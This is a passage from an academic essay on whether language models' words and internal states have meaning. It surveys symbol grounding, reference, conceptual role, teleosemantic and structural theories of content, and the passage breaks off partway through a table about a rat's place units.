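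Searle's argument can still be applied to a language model, even though no one wrote its rules by hand. Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he imagined a man carrying it out by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes. Someone with enough paper and time could likewise do a language model's multiplications by hand without learning any Chinese. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Searle aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) interprets his argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. This reading is more useful than a flat denial that the system understands, because some brains understand Chinese even though no single neuron does.

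### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion about programs and asked what they lacked. He criticized the theory that thinking consists of operations on a symbol system. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens that are combined according to explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes, and that people can systematically interpret as being about something. The printed word "horse" is arbitrary in this sense because nothing about its shape connects it to horses.

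Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and nothing else. If it is your second language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by relying on their first language and what they know of the world. If it is to be your first language, Harnad thought it couldn't be done. You would look up one string of meaningless marks and find another. His reasoning was roughly this:

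1. A definition gives the meaning of a word only to someone who already knows the meanings of the words in it.
2. In a purely symbolic system, symbols are connected only to other symbols.
3. So no symbol gets its meaning from within the system, and any meaning people find there comes from their own heads.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turns the first premise into a problem about networks of words. If K₀ is the set of words that a learner knows by some other means, then the words known after each further round of looking things up are

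Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ ∪ {w : every word in the definition of w is in Kₜ}

If K₀ is empty, nothing ever enters the set. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", the learner must already know one of the two words, and the same goes for any circle of definitions. Harnad now suggests that the smallest K₀ from which a learner can learn the whole dictionary may contain as few as 1,000 content words, among those that children learn earliest.

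In 1990 he wanted sensory representations to supply these first words. His solution included neural networks, which he thought were good candidates for learning the features that distinguish, for instance, horses from mules. He did not count them as symbol systems, because their states do not combine according to a formal syntax. A language model therefore falls outside his original argument. But its activation vectors are all computed from tokens and trained to predict further tokens, so it is reasonable to ask whether the network connects words to anything besides other words, or is only a much larger dictionary.

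Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) argues that a language model can't ground words in either of the two ways a learner can. A learner grounds a word directly by learning, through trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, or indirectly from a description made of words they have already grounded. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". A language model lacks the first thousand grounded words that the indirect way requires. Harnad calls its performance cheating because it recombines sentences written by people whose words were grounded. He allows that a model can teach someone what a zebra is, as a dictionary can, because only the learner's words have to be grounded.

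Harnad asks for a robot that can act on things, as well as talk about them, indistinguishably from a person, so adding a camera would not be enough. *Language writ large* (2025) explains why Searle's argument fails against such a robot. A program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run it and report that he understands nothing. He can't become the robot by running its program, because seeing and grasping also depend on physical parts. When Searle answered the robot reply, he placed himself behind the camera and treated it as a source of more symbols, whereas Harnad counts the camera and limbs as parts of the thing that might understand.

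The dictionary comparison is less convincing for a modern training corpus than for a list of definitions. A corpus also contains travel diaries, repair manuals and arguments about distances, and the patterns in these depend partly on what the world is like. Harnad's requirement that a system be able to act also seems too strong. A person who had been unable to move since birth, but could see and hear, could presumably still think about horses.

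### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, stated their claim in terms of learning. They called the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, its form. They treated meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. Most intents concern something outside language, such as getting a window opened.

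In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never been on land, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what one of them will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get by with general praise. Then a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks, and she asks how to defend herself. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, and it has no useful answer. The argument runs:

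1. Meaning relates expressions to intents, which are mostly about things outside language.
2. Text gives a learner only the expressions.
3. A learner who sees only one side of a relation can't work out the relation.
4. So a system trained only on text does not learn meaning, and some situation will eventually expose this.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. To support it, Bender and Koller imagined training a model on a vast amount of source code, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to execute one. They also gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the prompt "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would also fail.

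That prediction did badly. GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers within the year, and current systems do much harder mathematics, write working software and give sensible advice about bears. But these results don't cleanly test the third step, because the octopus overheard only two people, whereas language models are trained on text that includes many camping guides. Most current assistants have also been fine-tuned, and many take images as input.

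Even a clean test would not affect Searle's argument, which assumes perfect performance from the start. Harnad concedes that language models pass the verbal form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He was surprised by this, but he hasn't changed his mind about understanding. Bender and Koller could likewise keep their definition of meaning and say that systems without it turned out to be more capable than they expected. That would weaken their argument, however, because the octopus example was persuasive on the grounds that the octopus's ignorance was bound to show. If the ignorance never shows in conversation, they need some other reason to believe that it is there. In 2022, before most of this progress, a survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found researchers in language processing about evenly split on whether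 a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Asking which expressions are equal

Bender and Koller raised a difficulty for their own programming example. Programmers write tests that they expect to pass, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", so source code contains evidence about the values of its expressions even if nobody runs it. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from such evidence.

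In their model, an expression e has a value in a context κ, which is the text before and after it. They write this value as ⟦e | κ⟧. The learner never sees any values, but it may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

A(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner can ask finitely many questions and must then turn each expression into an internal representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages can be emulated if a single method does this without error for every language in the class.

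Merrill and colleagues first proved that this is possible for all "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Sums are an example, since "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the given expression, and stops at the first "yes". It stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "5+3", so the two sums receive the same representation. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

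This learner can still be ignorant of what the values are. Let π be any rule that swaps values one for one. Then

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when π(⟦e | κ⟧) = π(⟦e′ | κ⟧)

so every answer stays the same after the swap. A learner could find out that "Warsaw" and "the capital of Poland" have the same value, but these answers would not tell it whether that value is Warsaw or Prague. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding can't understand meaning if meaning is a matter of picking out objects in the world. Their proofs concern only whether it can emulate understanding.

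Their second theorem shows that no method works for every language in a class they constructed. Each language consists of short Python programs that define a function called leq(), which checks whether a number n is smaller than a secret number m. The number n varies from program to program, but m is fixed within a language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that the second program can tell, for every n, whether they have the same value. Suppose the learner asks whether they are equal for various numbers up to 1,000, and the answer is always "yes". The secret number could be infinite, in which case the two expressions are always equal, or it could be 1,001, in which case they differ from n = 1,001 onwards. The same doubt remains however large the numbers it asks about, so no finite set of questions is enough.

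The proof is sound, but it is weaker evidence against text-only systems than it appears. Whether a learner can run these programs depends on whether it knows m, not on whether it has a body. Even a learner with eyes and hands could not tell an infinite m from a very large one if it could make only finitely many observations. Merrill and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if n has an upper limit, because the learner can then search by halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

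Learning from real training data is harder than learning in the formal model in some ways and easier in others. The formal model's learner chooses its questions and always gets true answers, while a language model gets a fixed corpus that contains mistakes. But a language model doesn't have to be right about every program of any length, and people who understand a language make errors too. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't allow for error. They make no strong claim about natural language, though they suspect it is harder. Pronouns change their reference with the surrounding words, as variables do in code, and the reference of "that dog" depends on what is in front of the speaker, which their model leaves out. Text may also contain useful evidence other than statements of equality.

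*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports an experimental test of the idea. Networks of the same types as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early language model, learned from expressions in an artificial logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the networks could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. When the experimenters removed transparency and kept everything else the same, performance fell substantially. This broadly fits the theorems, although a drop in accuracy in small models does not show that learning meaning is impossible without transparency.

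### Inherited reference

Bender and Koller's second premise, that text supplies only expressions, leaves out where the expressions came from. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke. All he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief fits only Gödel. So neither Luke's beliefs nor any experience of Peano can explain why his word refers to Peano.

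Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano through a chain of speakers and writers. What a word refers to can also depend on experts. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because they defer to people who can. Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence as Luke and prints the same false claim. The name has the same history in both cases. If the model counts as a member of the community, its word refers to Peano too, even though the model has had no contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that lack of contact is no reason to exclude the model, not that they have proved it is a member. Steffen Koch has defended a similar argument, also based on Kripke.

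A requirement that members of a community draw the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", would hardly be an obstacle for a language model, which specialises in connections between words. Intentions are a more serious problem. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Otherwise, calling a pet "Napoleon" would be a remark about the emperor. The requirement can't be that she intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then be talking about Gödel. If the intention to preserve a name's existing use has to be a mental state, we first have to establish that the model has mental states. If a stable tendency to continue that use is enough, pretraining probably supplies one, but the requirement is then so weak that meeting it shows little about the model.

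Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a weak causal link to earlier uses can give a word meaning. Their example is *n*-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. If *n* is 1,000, such a model mostly copies, and its words mean what they meant in the original, as they would in a photocopy. If *n* is 1, it picks each word without regard to the ones before. The result is nearly always gibberish, but they argue that each word still has a meaning derived from its earlier uses, because it is causally linked to them.

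Lederman and Mahowald find newly coined names harder to explain. Suppose that a language model writes a program, names one of its functions "merge_visits", and later explains what merge_visits does. Nobody has used that name before, so the model can't inherit its reference from a chain of earlier uses. Perhaps familiar words fix the reference, as when the police use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, but someone still has to introduce the name. Either the reader does so by taking it up, or the model does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the second option makes sense if the model has beliefs and intentions. It might have them according to interpretationism, the view that a system has such states whenever they explain its behaviour well. They don't think this requires consciousness, but it does require accepting a controversial theory of mind.

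The inheritance argument is plausible for ordinary words, but it does not establish that an internal state has original content. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. The name "Peano" still refers to Peano in a photocopy of Luke's message, and an *n*-gram model needs only a table of word frequencies to produce text. The meaning of either output can come entirely from the people who used the words before. Luke differs from a photocopier because the sentence gave him a belief he can use later, for instance in an exam. To show that a network resembles Luke, one would have to find an internal state that it uses in a similar way and explain why that state is about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain such content by arguing that training can give some internal states functions that concern the world.

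### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from internal states instead and argue that meaning arises mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. They object that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. But "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet and differ in meaning, and "unicorn" is meaningful although there are no unicorns. *Agentic Large Language Models*, summarising the argument, notes that people don't connect words such as "justice", "prime number" or "quark" directly with perception either. Text contains a lot of information about how such concepts are related.

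Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine a model's internal states to tell whether it has meanings, because conceptual role consists of relations among those states. Knowing the model's architecture, training data or objective is not enough. The inheritance argument gives no reason to examine internal states, since its conclusion about a word would be the same whatever happened inside the system that printed it.

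However, conceptual role has difficulty accounting for reference. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a different substance that looks and tastes exactly like water. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same inferences from "water", yet their words would have referred to different substances. Mandelkern and Linzen use the case to argue that inferences do not determine reference. Swapping values in Merrill and colleagues' model raises a similar problem, though one could appeal to shared structure and hope that a rich enough network of relations would fit only one set of things in the world.

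Mistakes are also hard to explain if inferences determine a concept's meaning. Suppose a model's concept of the capital of Poland leads it to infer "Kraków". If the concept's role includes every inference the system makes, this one helps define the concept, so the model has an unusual concept and has not misrepresented anything. To call the inference an error, we need a way to separate inferences that fix the meaning from those that violate it. The standard could come from what competent speakers infer, but then it, and perhaps the content too, would depend on people outside the system.

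Philosophers who explain meaning through inference usually include more than relations among words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* points out that even their theories require some interaction with the world, such as saying "this is a cat" when a cat is present, or acting on what someone has said. Including perception and action in a word's role makes it easier to explain why "cat" is about cats, but a system limited to text has no roles of that kind. Conceptual role therefore works best for logical and mathematical words, and is much less satisfactory for names like "Warsaw".

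The two replies could be combined. A network might have an internal state with roughly the role that the concept of Peano has in people, and might have acquired it from sentences whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. The network would then be in much the same position as Luke. But the history belongs to the word. Someone who defends the combined reply still has to explain why that history should also apply to a pattern of activation that the network computes from the word, and what it would take for that pattern to misrepresent Peano.

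## Theories that explain content by information, use and function

A name like "Peano" is a hard case for a theory of content, because its history involves people who already had thoughts about the man. Philosophers who want to explain original content usually start with simpler creatures, and they try to use only things that have no content themselves, such as causes, correlations and natural selection. Their favourite example is a frog catching flies. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark objects moving past. If the frog snaps at a thrown pellet, has the cell misrepresented the pellet as a fly, or has it correctly represented something small and dark?

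### Information

Similarity can't answer this because it holds in both directions, as Craik noticed, while causation holds in only one. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to explain why philosophers turned to causes in the late 1970s. In 1981 Fred Dretske recast the idea in terms of information. He required a signal to make its source certain, which few real signals do, and work on neural networks now usually relies on a less strict measure, mutual information.

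Let R be the state of the frog's cell (firing or silent) and Z whether a fly is present. The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z)

Suppose that a fly is present on half of all trials, and the cell fires on 90 percent of the trials with a fly and 10 percent of those without. Overall it fires half the time, so H(R) is 1 bit. Once we know whether there is a fly, much less uncertainty remains:

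H(R | Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

I(R; Z) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A perfect detector would carry 1 bit, and a cell that fired at random would carry none.

Any useful fly detector has to carry some information about flies, but carrying information about flies is not the same as representing them. Mutual information is symmetric, so the fly also carries 0.53 bits about the cell. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the cell's responses are correct, since a cell that fired on 10 percent of the trials with a fly and 90 percent of those without would carry the same amount.

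The figure also depends on how common flies are. If a fly appeared on only 1 percent of trials, the same cell would carry about 0.025 bits, and only one in twelve of its firings would coincide with a fly. The cell could still be a fly detector. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may do better with a predator detector that gives many false alarms than with one that misses a single predator.

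The main problem with explaining content by information alone is that information is everywhere. Smoke carries information about fire and a tree's rings carry information about its age, but smoke can't be mistaken about fire. In large networks, many correlations may also be accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and the properties researchers look for grows with the model's size.

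### The disjunction problem

Now suppose that the frog lives among bees as well as flies, and the cell responds to both. There is a fly on half of the trials, a bee on a quarter, and neither on the rest. The cell fires on 90 percent of the trials with either insect and on 10 percent of the others. Its firing then carries about 0.15 bits of information about whether there is a fly, but 0.41 bits about whether there is a fly or a bee. If a state were about whatever it carries most information about, the cell's firing would be about flies-or-bees, and firing at a bee would be correct. One could then add whatever caused the remaining false alarms, perhaps a shadow or a falling leaf, until nothing counted as an error.

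The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises wherever a theory lets all of a state's causes contribute to its content. A related difficulty is explaining why the cell represents the fly rather than a closer cause. The cell also carries information about every cause in the chain between them, including the light the fly reflects and the pattern it casts on the retina.

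An early proposal was to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, with good light and a clear view. This excludes bees that the frog mistakes for flies at dusk and drugs that set off the cell. But a fly in good light still casts a pattern on the retina, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the cell's state is about the fly or the pattern. It also doesn't explain why a state that is about flies in good light should still be about flies at dusk, rather than about flies-or-bees.

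### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer was that some causes are more basic than others. A state R is about flies if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because flies do, whereas flies would go on causing R without those other links.
3. This dependence holds at any given moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

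The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't about food.

The theory works well for a person who sees a bee in poor light and thinks "fly". If flies stopped making her think "fly", bees would stop too. If she learned to tell bees from flies, flies would still make her think "fly". So the thought is about flies, and she is wrong about the bee, however often she makes the mistake.

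Fodor's theory works less well for a creature that can't tell flies from bees. Anything that stopped its cell from responding to flies would also stop it from responding to bees, and vice versa, so neither link is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called "jade". Fodor was willing to accept that a frog's state is about little black things, in which case the frog isn't wrong about the pellet.

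Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that an electrode could set off almost any brain state, and this link would not depend on flies. Fodor's test also implies that the cell is about the retinal pattern, because the pattern is the more basic cause. If flies changed colour, the old pattern would still set off the cell, but if the cell stopped responding to the pattern, it would stop responding to flies.

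One may also wonder why such dependences exist. In the person's case, the natural explanation is that a bee makes her think "fly" because she mistakes it for a fly, but this uses the content that the theory was meant to explain. Fodor could reply that he only has to state a condition without mentioning content, and needn't explain how anything comes to meet it. That reply is fair, but it gives a researcher very little to look for inside an animal or a network.

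### Use and selected function

Another response is to ask what a system does with the information. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that would be useful to a system, information in a format the system could use, and information it does use. The retina's output carries information about which object an animal is looking at, but that information needs much more processing before it can guide behaviour. A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze wall that is easy to read out but irrelevant to finding the food. Requiring that a system use the information rules out most correlations in nature. A tree, for example, does not use the information in its rings.

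Use alone still doesn't allow for error. The frog uses its cell to catch flies, but it also snaps at bees when the cell fires. As with the edge cells in the visual cortex, whether snapping at a bee is a mistake depends on the cell's function. A column of mercury rises with temperature but also responds to air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function decides which it measures. People assign a thermometer its function, while an animal's organs and cells can get theirs from natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that can't pump. Philosophers call theories that base content on such functions teleosemantics.

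Dretske looked for such functions in learning. He first suggested that a state gets its content during a training period, such as when a teacher trains an animal to respond to dogs. If a fox sets off the state afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox in the last lesson would have set it off too, so the animal could equally have learned "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention can't rule this out, because that intention already has content.

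In 1988 Dretske put more weight on why a system uses the state. Suppose a rat gets food when it presses a lever while a tone is playing. Some state in its brain responds to the tone, and learning makes this state a cause of pressing because it indicates the tone. The state then has the function of indicating the tone. This is a clear improvement because the information, and not only the timing, now has a role in the explanation.

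Ruth Millikan explains a state's content by the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. In the frog these are the mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. They helped the frog's ancestors survive when the tongue caught food, so the cell's activity is about food. Reliability matters little on this view. Beavers slap the water with their tails at the slightest sign of danger, and other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but diving helps only when there is danger, so the slap is about danger.

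Karen Neander starts from the mechanisms that produce a state and asks what they were selected to respond to. Her main example was the toad. T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire when something long and thin moves lengthwise, as a worm does, even if it is a strip of cardboard. The cells respond to shape and movement, not to nutritional value, which the toad can't see. Neander concluded that their firing is about the visible features.

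### What the frog's cell is about

These theories use much the same facts about the frog, and they disagree about what its cell represents.

| Theory | What the cell is about | Is firing at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Everything it carries information about | No |
| Fodor | A little black thing | No |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Millikan | Food | Yes |

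Millikan's answer explains why frogs benefit from having the cell, and why a frog that lives among pellets will starve. Neander's answer is more useful for explaining how the frog finds its target, or why it ignores a fly that sits still. Its drawback is that a healthy frog is hardly ever wrong, because on her kind of theory misrepresentation usually requires something in the animal to malfunction. Living among pellets is bad luck for the frog, but it isn't a malfunction.

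Fodor thought the disagreement revealed a flaw in the whole approach. In the frog's natural surroundings, small dark moving things were mostly food, so selection for detecting them was also selection for detecting food. Defenders of the approach reply that only the food explains why the frog's ancestors survived. That is true, but then perhaps the frog's state should be about whatever nourishes frogs, rather than about flies.

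Others deny that there has to be a single answer. One could say that the toad's cells have the function of responding to both the wormlike shape and prey, and that they represent both. In *Teleosemantics and the frogs* (2024), Millikan complains about the outsized literature that grew from the assumption that teleosemantics must give the frog's state a determinate content. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think such worries are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Allowing both answers is reasonable for frogs, since a biologist can use either description. It is harder to accept for a language model, whose state may represent a pattern of words or the city of Warsaw, because whether the state is grounded depends on which of these it represents.

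Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are more sceptical. They think teleosemantics explains how a state can be directed at something, but not how it can have content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, distinguish two demands in this objection. Content must be capable of being true or false, and it must be able to present the same thing in different ways, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and doesn't have to meet the second. If they are right, a frog's state can be wrong about what is in front of it even if nothing determines whether it presents the fly as a fly or as food.

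### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea thought Millikan had paid too little attention to where a state comes from. If calling the frog's state "correct" only means that the conditions for a successful snap were present, then its correctness barely explains why the snap succeeded. In *Consumers Need Information*, Shea proposed that the state must also carry information about those conditions.

His 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* builds this into a general theory. Its central notion is a task function, which is an outcome that meets two requirements. The system must produce it robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. A squirrel that gets to a bird feeder by climbing the pole, and gets there along a branch when someone greases the pole, reaches the feeder robustly. The outcome must also be stabilised, meaning that its past consequences help explain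 why the system produces it now. This can happen in three ways:

- Evolution stabilises an outcome when it helped the animal's ancestors to survive and reproduce.
- Learning stabilises it when feedback makes the animal more likely to repeat what worked.
- Persistence stabilises it when the outcome keeps the individual itself going. An animal that finds food lives to look for food again.

On this view, a state represents whatever information it carries that helps explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must hold over a range of cases and for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences. For the squirrel, the explanation might include a state that correlates with the feeder's position. Describing every muscle movement on every route instead would give a different explanation for each route and miss what they have in common.

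Shea's theory uses both information, as Dretske's does, and selection, as Millikan's and Neander's do, without tying either to biological evolution. Artificial networks could therefore have content under this theory, since they learn from feedback, though it remains to be shown which functions their training gives them.

### Swampman

If content depends on how a state came about, two physically identical creatures could differ in what they represent. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. It has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a selected-function theory its states have no content. Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of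 Millikan, Dretske, Neander and David Papineau among the targets of this intuition.

Davidson didn't share this intuition. He used the case to support his view that thoughts depend on a history of contact with things, and he denied that his duplicate would have thoughts. Teleosemanticists often reply that they are trying to discover what constitutes content in actual animals, much as chemists discovered what water is. So intuitions about Swampman needn't count against their theory, just as a liquid that only looks like water doesn't count against the chemists' account.

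Shea concedes more in his reply, as Landau and Keren describe it. He holds that Swampman's states have no settled content when Swampman first appears, but can acquire it once he starts to learn from feedback.

Both replies weaken the objection, but neither explains why history matters so much. Swampman gets out of the way of a bus just as Davidson would, and the causes inside his head are the same. If content helps explain why Davidson steps aside, it is odd that a perfect copy can do the same without any content. A defender can say that selection explains why Davidson's states suit his surroundings so well, whereas in Swampman the fit is a coincidence. That difference is real, but it concerns how the two came to have these states more than how the states produce their behavior.

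Suppose a random number generator happened to print the exact weights of a trained language model. Every measurement and intervention would give the same results on both models. A strict selected-function theorist would still have to say that only the trained model had content to begin with. The theorist could also attribute content to an ordinary copy of the trained model, because the training explains why the copy has those weights.

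### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding tries to specify what a researcher should measure in a network, which theories of content for frogs don't do. In her first example, she imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, judging whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb.

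Harding divides a system into an earlier part, which turns an input into an activation vector, and a later part, which turns the vector into an output. Over a whole task there are many inputs and so many vectors, which together form a pattern of activations. The pattern represents a property, such as being a verb, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
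- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for a vector to misrepresent the property for some input.

She tests for information with a probe. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known, so it gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

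If nouns and verbs are equally common, the entropy H(Z) of a word's part of speech is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb. To determine whether the system uses this information, Harding asks whether it would do worse if the information were reduced and the vector otherwise left unchanged. Researchers can test this by intervening on the vector. A vector misrepresents a word if it causes the later part of the system to process the word as though it had a property it lacks.

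The criteria concern patterns because a single vector carries no mutual information. A variable that never changes can't reduce uncertainty about anything. One vector can be informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole pattern, as a letter of a cipher has meaning only given the key. So even the claim that BERT got a particular word wrong depends on how BERT processes many others.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a full theory. She lets the researcher choose the task and the measure of good performance, which she says is meant to avoid the grounding problem. She argues that even if networks had no content of their own, engineers would still need a principled way to find the states that explain a model's errors. That is a sound reason for the project, but letting the researcher choose the task limits what a positive result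 can show. If a researcher decides that the task is to judge grammar, the standard by which "waltzes" counts as an error comes from the researcher. To show original content, one would have to find a task that the system has whether or not anyone chose it, such as one of Shea's task functions.

### Yetman's criteria

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions. He claims that together they are enough for representation, and leaves open whether each is necessary. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

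- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He explains them with a paper map of Toronto. Someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk wouldn't be exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink supply, because its owner does nothing related to it. The requirement of robust behaviour distinguishes representation from a stored list of answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer to 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers and can combine them should be able to give one.

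Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a particular task, because he thinks an account limited to one task misses how general a representation can be. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between any other two points in the city, and the same map explains the owner's success on either trip. His criticism has some force, because the sunburst maze and the bats' shortcuts were interesting for testing whether an animal could put what it had learned to a new use.

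He also rejects two requirements that Harding takes from Shea. The first is that representing correctly should explain success. Suppose the owner holds the map upside down relative to the compass and makes only half of the right turns it indicates. She will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. The second is the criterion of misrepresentation. A map might show the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, and a driver who kept to the highways would never notice. Yetman doesn't deny that representations can be inaccurate, but he sees no need to include error in a test for representation, because whether a representation leads to success or failure depends on how the system uses it.

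The comparison with maps makes this look more convincing than it is. A printed map of Toronto remains a map of Toronto when its owner misuses it, because mapmakers settled what it was about. Nobody did that for a state inside a network. A frog might have a cell that usually fires when there is no fly and falls silent when there is one. If the frog snapped whenever the cell fired, we could say either that it had a good fly detector and used it backwards, or that it had a very bad one. If it snapped when the cell was silent, we would say that silence stood for a fly. Whether the state is correct seems to depend on how the system uses it and what that use is for, and Yetman's conditions don't mention what the use is for.

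The four conditions also leave the disjunction problem unsolved. The frog's behaviour is related to flies, to food and to small dark things, and its cell may meet all four conditions for representing each of them. Yetman can accept this, because his aim is to show that language models process representations and don't just look up stored answers. He is explicitly neutral on whether the models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world. A state that helps a model handle the word "Warsaw" in new sentences could meet his conditions for representing the word, and perhaps also the city.

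## Theories that explain content by shared structure

Theories based on information and function usually connect one state to one thing, such as a cell's firing to a fly. Maps work differently. A single dot on a map of Toronto has no particular connection to Union Station by itself, but the dots together are arranged as the places are. Some philosophers think that internal states get their content in a similar way, from their relations to one another. If so, a language model could conceivably represent Warsaw without any contact with the city, provided its states for Warsaw, Prague and other cities were related as the cities are.

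### Four units and four places

A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines it, following Shea, for a relation V among vehicles v₁, v₂, … and a relation H among things in the world. A function f from the vehicles to the things is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

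Suppose a rat lives on a straight track with a nest, a gate, a pond and a feeder, in that order. Let H be the relation of being neighbours, so it holds between nest and gate, gate and pond, and pond and feeder. A researcher records four units in the rat's brain, numbers them in the order she found them, and measures how strongly each pair's activity is correlated. Let V hold between two units if their correlation is above 0.3, and let f map u₃ to the nest, u₁ to the gate, u₄ to the pond and u₂ to the feeder.

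| Units | Correlation | Places under f | Neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, u₃ | 0.5 | gate, nest | Yes |
| u₁, u₄ | 0.4 | gate, pond | Yes |
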